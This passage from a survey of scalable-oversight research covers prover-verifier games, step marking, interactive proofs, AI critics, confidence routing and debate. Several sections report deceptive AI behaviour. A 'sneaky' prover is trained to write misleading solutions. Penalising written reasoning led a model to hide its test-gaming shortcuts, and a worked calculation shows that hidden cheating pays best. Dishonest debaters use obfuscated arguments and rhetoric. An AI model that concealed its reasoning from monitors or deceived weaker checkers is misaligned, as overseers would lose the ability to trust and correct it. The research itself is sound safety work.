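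Contractors given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the trained model solved substantially more problems than the original model, and contractors judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the original's, but no better.

The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They think their experiment may overstate it, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Instead, one model could solve the problem without having to make its working easy to follow, and a second model could turn the result into a clear proof.

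Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the training rounds, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. It suggests that solutions which fool a small model also tend to fool people, which supports using small models in place of human checkers. But it also means that the training produces a model skilled at writing misleading solutions. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so anyone who deploys the helpful one also deploys the sneaky one.

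The method also depended on the gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover did well at mathematics, but its solutions were again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures, but they suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right about weak verifiers, training against a stand-in for human judgement may stop working once a model is far enough ahead of people.

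A more immediate obstacle is that the training needs an answer key. If the experts' key is wrong on some kind of question, training rewards the helpful prover for defending their mistake and the sneaky prover for arguing for the truth, and the verifier learns to prefer the mistake. For example, physicists in 1880 generally believed that light travels through an aether, so a key they wrote would have trained the helpful prover to write clear, well-organised derivations that assume the aether exists.

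Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on questions with known answers will also write clear explanations when the answers are unknown. They trained on only one set of problems, so they couldn't test this. They also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. The verifier still needed the answer key. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly, but that result came from another flawed pilot study.

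In 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day studied when the stable outcomes of such games correspond to valid proof systems. In the same year, Amit and colleagues described models that learn to prove each answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier, which continues to check answers after training. A hand-written verifier can't learn errors from an answer key, but someone has to be able to write it, and nobody can do that for most fuzzy tasks.

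### Marking each step

In step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Developers train a model to predict those marks and use its predictions as a reward or to choose between solutions. Because this method doesn't require the correct final answer, it is attractive for questions whose answers nobody knows. A prover-verifier game does require that answer, though it doesn't need people to judge the reasoning.

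Marking each step also fixes a problem with training on final answers alone, which rewards a lucky guess or a solution with two errors that cancel out as much as a sound argument. Recchia and colleagues cite an early comparison by Uesato and colleagues (2022), which suggested that feedback on steps might catch errors that training on final answers misses. The larger study by Lightman and colleagues, described earlier, then found a clear advantage for marking steps on competition mathematics, though the marking was expensive.

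Outside mathematics, people may not agree on how to mark each step of an explanation. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2020 by showing each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Bologna and colleagues found that when physicians judged health answers sentence by sentence, agreement rose on whether a sentence was correct but fell sharply on whether it was relevant. A model trained on such marks would get a fairly consistent signal about false statements and a very noisy one about irrelevant ones. It might get no signal about a missing warning, because there is no sentence to mark.

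Random mistakes in the marks are probably the smaller problem. If a marker has an independent 90% chance of judging each step correctly, only 12% of 20-step solutions will have all their marks right. But similar steps recur across thousands of solutions, so these mistakes largely average out in training.

Mistakes that specialists share do more harm than individual ones. Suppose they all wrongly believe that any drug that lowers a certain blood marker also prolongs life. They would all mark that inference as correct, and training would reward it wherever it appeared. Rewarding final answers could work better here if developers waited for a trial that counted deaths, which would take longer than marking each step but wouldn't depend on what the specialists believe.

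### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

People can also leave the model as it is and change how they question it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats a conversation between a person and a model as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes, but the paper allows for human error.

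One of their examples is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two overlapping sessions, and picks one at random. The model has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a broken one, whatever the model writes. The organiser can reject the claim after one failed check but needs many passed checks to accept it.

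The guarantee against accepting a false claim depends on two rates. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A check then catches a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q), because the check has to expose the error and the person has to perform it properly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so the probability that a false claim passes one check is at most

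1 − c(1 − q)

The limits for successive checks multiply together. The person decides in advance how much risk of accepting a false claim to tolerate, and accepts the claim only when the product falls to that level.

In a worked example, a model multiplies two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, known as matrices, and a person wants to keep the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5%. The person could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if done correctly. The alternative is to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time and each small check about 99% of the time:

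| Review | Chance of accepting a wrong product, at most | Chance of accepting a right product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet the 5% target. They are slightly more likely to reject a correct product, because it has to pass all five. But their advantage depends on the assumed reliabilities, which nobody has measured. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental effort of the full multiplication, that method also meets the target, with a 3.4% risk of accepting a wrong product and a 96.6% chance of accepting a correct one.

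Small checks also help little when each one rarely finds an error. If the conference organiser performs each check correctly 90% of the time, a bad schedule can pass a random check with a probability of up to 99.1%. The organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude contested judgements from the framework, which covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Mistakes that experts share are a problem even for these claims. The rate c must hold for every check that might come up, however the model has steered the conversation, so a person's average success rate isn't enough. If all experts misread a certain kind of evidence, c is zero for checks that depend on it. The formula then gives 1, so a false claim could pass every time, and repeating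 the check doesn't help.

Nobody has yet tested the method on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model questions another, but without the checks that the guarantee requires. They measured how often the questioner accepted an answer that the other model never changed. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no longer a sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the questioner, did better on the same exam, where Gemini accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Some of the "wrong" answers may be right, because the exam's official answers contain errors, but the difference between the two pairs suggests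 that the questioner needs enough knowledge to tell whether a reply is good.

### Penalising a model's private reasoning

Safety researchers benefit from being able to read a model's written reasoning, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) notes. But if a model is penalised for writing that it plans to cheat, it can improve its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it.

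Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests and loses 0.8 points when its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and shortcuts always pass. An honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, a shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.2, and one that it doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than a shortcut the model mentions, but a hidden shortcut still earns the most.

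Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

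The two increases compound. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This evidence comes from one small run, and Google had to infer shortcuts from features of the solutions. But a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning supports the explanation, because the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

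How much a model can hide in its reasoning depends partly on how well it can control what it writes there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist. This doesn't show that the model hides anything in ordinary use, or that a penalty gave it this control.

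Methods for making explanations clearer also carry this risk. In the prover-verifier experiment, the verifier scored the model's own working, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on such text could encourage a model to conceal its intentions. Step-by-step supervision can create the same pressure if the graded steps are the model's private reasoning, especially on problems that the model can solve without writing anything down.

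Kirchner and colleagues suggest an arrangement with two models that would avoid direct pressure on the reasoning. Developers would leave the first model's reasoning alone for monitors to read, and train only the second model's explanation for clarity. That is enough for a mathematical proof. For a summary of disputed evidence, the judge would still want to know whether the second model had left out doubts in the first model's reasoning, and checking that means reading the long, untidy text that the explanation was supposed to replace.

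## Help from AI assistants and critics

A judge who can't check an answer alone can question the AI model that gave it, or use a second model trained to find flaws. With this help, people often reach more accurate verdicts, but in several experiments they also corrected fewer of the model's mistakes.

### Talking to the model

As mentioned earlier, participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues did better with a chatbot's help than either they or the chatbot did alone:

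| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Estimate for experts, or readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to see whether the answers were consistent. On the stories, participants asked for quotations and looked for them in the text.

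The results come from only four people per task, who were often overconfident. Their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they asked nothing. This evidence is indirect, since people probably also ask more about harder questions.

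A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the observed score. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. The chatbot was also right 57% of the time when asked directly. If the person follows the chatbot instead of guessing, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, even though the person never judges the chatbot's answers.

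The advantage shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would score 97%, and someone who knows only things that the model also knows would add nothing.

The strategy can't explain the story results, because participants had no time to read the stories and so knew few answers to begin with. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and outcome in the story task. The story results are therefore better evidence that talking to a model can help people judge it, at least when they have a text to check its claims against.

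### When people know less than the model

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, 192 participants each answered four questions on unfamiliar subjects: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answers.

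The model's initial answer was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 questions in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. Their overall score implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly, so overruling the model lost them more correct answers than it gained.

Only some of the 72 successes came from careful questioning. In 20 cases, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got it to give contradictory statements, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. The rest were mostly luck, and in four cases the participant had apparently moved the answer slider the wrong way. Good questioning corrected about a fifth of the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled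 at deceiving.

Participants who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, while the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They had a clearer advantage on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

A second experiment gave people web access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each read the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. Half of them also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check each answer. The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference.

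Ten more people did the research without any AI help and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held anyone back, but the answers brought no visible benefit.

Participants' research made them more confident even in the model's wrong answers. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed an error. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a novice's search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A search that turns up nothing should raise the novice's confidence from 75% to only 79%.

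The model's research questions did little to improve these searches. Specialists thought that only 39% of the questions written for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Specialists would search better than these participants, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker in expert judges. Searching helps less if the whole field shares a mistake, as physicists once did about the aether, because the sources will contain the same mistake.

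The kind of task also matters. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone, but they did better at creating content. Judging whether an answer is right is a decision, while writing a review of the answer is closer to creating content. This difference may be one reason experiments with AI critics have had better results.

### Models trained to find flaws

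A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique explaining what is wrong with the answer. Saunders and colleagues tested critics on text summaries in 2022. According to Recchia and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT to review computer code. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the difficulty is that someone has to judge the critiques. A reviewer may not know whether an obscure complaint is justified, or what a critique has missed. They dealt with this by having people plant errors:

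1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that a model has written, and describes the bug. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one attempt out of three.
2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program, knowing what is wrong with it.
3. The developers train the critic on these rankings by RLHF.
4. When the critic is in use, a search program generates 28 versions of each critique and picks one by its reward score, plus or minus an adjustment for the number of passages it criticises.

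The critic caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that models had produced naturally, raters preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People had already caught those bugs, so this result doesn't show how well the critic finds errors that people miss. There is better evidence from ChatGPT's training data, where the critic found hundreds of errors in tasks, mostly outside programming, that human raters had marked as flawless.

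Critics also invent flaws. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but contain more imaginary ones and more trivial complaints, and the adjustment in the last step lets developers choose between thoroughness and caution. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 programs have a serious bug:

| | Real bugs caught | Sound programs wrongly flagged | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious critic | 50 | 45 | 53% |
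| Thorough critic | 80 | 270 | 23% |

A programmer can often run the code to see which warnings are real, so the thorough critic may be worth the extra work. Someone judging a disputed research summary has no such test and would either accept many invented flaws or start to ignore the critic.

People can filter out some of the bugs that a critic model invents. When contractors wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false complaints, which requires enough knowledge to recognise them.

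Planting errors also requires knowing what a correct answer looks like. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when the answers were unaltered, and training on those rankings produced worse critics. Specialists who share a misconception can't plant it as an error, because they believe it is true. A critic trained on their rankings might learn to object to correct answers that contradict the misconception.

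### Finding the real flaw

Like a human judge, a critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose a treatment plan is dangerous because the patient is allergic to the drug, but the critic objects to the dose. A doctor who relies on the critique will change the dose and still prescribe the drug.

Recchia and colleagues used their *FindTheFlaws* datasets to test models from 2024 and 2025 for this. The models judged whether each solution or sentence was correct, and if not, they described the error. Another model then decided whether this was the same error that experts had identified. For some of the material, other experts did the same tasks:

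| Material | Verdict score, best model | Verdict score, experts | Real flaw named, best model | Real flaw named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for a bad reason | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
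| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The verdict score, F1, combines precision (the share of items judged correct that were correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the judge recognised). A perfect judge scores 1. F1 is not a simple percentage, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of flaws named.

Models that are about equally good at judging solutions can differ in how well they identify flaws. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was. Measuring only verdicts would have made them look like equally good critics.

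The experts' low scores on medical questions come from a single clinician. A verdict score of 0.55 is not far above the 0.44 that anyone would get by accepting every solution. Several clinicians helped establish the reference answers, so the 34% may reflect disagreement between doctors as well as missed errors. On the sentences about surgery, where the experts' verdict was the majority view of three clinicians, they did about as well as the best model, but that comparison includes only 39 flawed sentences.

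Both models and experts did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a bad reason. Training on verdicts can't correct this kind of mistake, because the verdict is already right. The experts' score of 26% suggests they did not always agree on what the flaw was, and Recchia and colleagues note that some of these items may be ambiguous.

### Using confidence to divide the work

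Instead of having people and AI work together on every case, developers can let an AI system judge the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. Compared with using the AI system alone, the change in accuracy is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI system's accuracy on them)

People can therefore be worse than the system overall and still help, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

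*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this worked. The Google DeepMind team had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini models had written. The AI system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with its most common verdict. Overall, the AI system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

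The system passed a sentence to people when its confidence was 62% or lower. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences it passed on, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Using the people's answers for these sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the result is probably slightly too high, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI system alone.

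They then tried different kinds of help on the 280 sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages, shown without a verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69% to 73%. With this help, people were more accurate when the system's own verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. When people also saw the system's reasoning and verdict, they followed the verdict more often whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. With the quotations and a majority vote, the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences reached 91.3%.

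In a later round, after people had gained practice, individuals without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Two studies from 2026 found much smaller gains on a wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain led both, as well as the Google DeepMind study, so the weaker results don't come from a sceptic.

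Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions ranging from science to detecting deception. Dividing the questions between people and an AI model by confidence gave an accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to which questions to hand over to people. People also did worse than the model on the questions it was least confident about, scoring 28.4% against its 37.7%.

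Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's score on those questions to 38.3%. The gain was 17 points where the model was right and only 5 where it was wrong, and the 5-point gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to accept the model's correct suggestions, which adds little to using the model alone.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Groups of three people without help were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model was right on 65.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. Some of that 12.7% is probably luck that no rule could exploit, since someone guessing between two options would be right on about half of the items the model gets wrong.

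The rules they tested captured almost none of it. For each of 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, they kept the rule that did best, which should bias the results upward. On average, these rules were still 0.3 points less accurate than people or the model, whichever was better.

AI assistance made people less useful as a check. They received either three possible answers with reasons or a list of smaller questions, many of which the model had already answered. The table shows how often groups were right on items where the model, working separately, was right or wrong:

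| Help | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes, because the study was not designed to test that. But the pattern matches the earlier experiments, in which people accepted more of the model's answers, including wrong ones. Letting people choose from a list of alternatives did little to keep them from accepting wrong answers. On a set of questions about deception, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was on the list, people picked the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer the model preferred, so the wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason.

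Using confidence to divide the work also fails when the model is confidently wrong, and better assistance can't fix this. If a model has learned a misconception from its training data, it may give the same wrong answer in all 50 attempts, so the case never reaches a person. If experts share the misconception, sending them the case won't help either. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice, and testing methods that rely on confidence on questions the model gets wrong with high confidence.

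## Debate before a judge who can be wrong

A judge who can't tell whether a critic's complaint is justified could ask for a reply to it, and then for a reply to the reply. In a debate, two AI models argue against each other in this way, and the judge picks the winner. Ideally, the argument narrows to a point the judge can settle, even if the original question was far too hard. The verdict then depends on the judge being right about that last point, which the debaters choose.

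### Why the truth should win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while at OpenAI:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards each model for winning, and one model's win is the other's loss.

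The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth should be a model's best way to win. Irving and his co-authors treat the claim as something to test, and expect the answer to vary between settings.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport service, rather than compare every destination. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so the exchange is also evidence about the arguments nobody made. That inference fails if a debater overlooks their best argument.

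Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 1,048,576 numbers are prime, and how many of those primes are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some subtraction and checks whether one number is prime, instead of checking more than a million.

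In theory, debate extends what a limited judge can supervise. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With ideal debaters, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with reasonable memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

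Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. Unlike debaters who make claims in words, however, neither player could lie about a pixel.

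They worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. A debate about light in 1880 could have narrowed quickly to whether a wave can travel without a medium, a short, clear question that most leading physicists would have answered incorrectly.

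### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail before it reaches the judge's final question. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators don't know. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving said that people in these experiments debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. The researchers found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but then found one they couldn't fix.

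A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake. The honest debater might suspect a mistake without being able to find it, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Often neither debater knew where the mistake was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Irving said in the interview that it still has no good solution.

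*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a practical amount of time. One debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

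*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents an earlier design that lets the honest side win with limited computing power. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that it requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, debaters would have to document how and why every part works, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

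Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely a "yes" is to be correct.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probabilities that they are true.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim.
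4. In the last round, a person judges what remains. Alice earns points if she was right about the direction of Bob's errors, and more points for larger errors.

Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being it. Alice has to pick a claim, and it will probably be a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Bob has still rejected her overall claim by saying that one of the ten was false, so Alice can no longer win the debate by hiding a flaw from everyone.

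The protocol makes it harder to win with an honest argument, since Bob can cast a little doubt on many claims at once. Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

For example, a claim might depend on whether most of 99 papers support it. If 66 do, 17 of them (about a quarter) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

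When Alice's only correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Alice must also be able to answer all of her smaller claims correctly. The protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Even experts can miss a flaw in an argument of this kind. The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses a different definition of stability.

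### Checking a random part of the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents simpler rules that work for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or pick one claim to debate further.

Bob can pick claims at random, so he doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, when fewer than half do. Then at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Eleven picks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

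The chances multiply when each paper needs its own debate. If the argument has three levels and Bob has a one in four chance at each, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie. He would need 191 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing it. By comparison, with 99 claims under every claim, the full argument would have almost a million claims at its lowest level.

Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. To improve on this, researchers would have to assume more about how people judge.

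These theorems take the judge's answers as the standard of truth, so they don't show how to correct a judge who is wrong. A stable argument can tolerate some mistakes. If Alice knows that the judge will wrongly dismiss five of her 66 papers, she can give those up and still have a majority with 61. If the judge shares a common misconception and dismisses 17, she has only 49 left, and her correct claim will lose.

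### Debates judged by people

The first experiments were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Later studies had better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this advantage weakens when the judge can see the text, so some of it probably came from the debaters finding the relevant passages. In 2024, a study led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind tested debates without hidden information and found no consistent advantage over having judges answer the questions directly.

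*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which tested whether debate can change people's minds when they start out wrong. Each of the 507 participants chose between two statements about one of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger flight. They then took part in one of several procedures. In the basic one, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

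| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the participant asks questions. Consultancy did not improve participants' accuracy, but debate did, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, people who read a debate ended up only about eight points above guessing. They had also started below 50%, which left them more room to improve than the consultancy group had.

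Carro and colleagues produced the last two rows by combining the same participants' individual answers into group verdicts afterwards, with confident judges counting for more in the weighted vote. When participants instead discussed the debate with each other, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after. Confidence was somewhat informative, since 75% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but only 28% of all verdicts were that confident.

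None of the participants was an expert on the topic, so the experiment shows only that debate can correct some false beliefs that laypeople hold, often weakly. An expert who has published work based on a false belief may be harder to persuade, or may follow the arguments better.

A debater can win by means other than better arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had access to the same facts. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

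Overall, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary test, so rhetoric chosen at random might have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select the rhetoric that works. If both sides learn to use rhetoric equally well, the effects may partly cancel. The experiment couldn't test this because only one side in each debate used the rewritten rhetoric.

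### When the judge is a weaker model

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in training, so developers may use AI judges. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with eight models as judges and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's.

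The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, so the debate slightly reinforced the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% under the same instruction. A belief a model is instructed to hold may not behave like one it learned in training, but these results give little reason to expect debate to correct an AI judge's misconceptions automatically.

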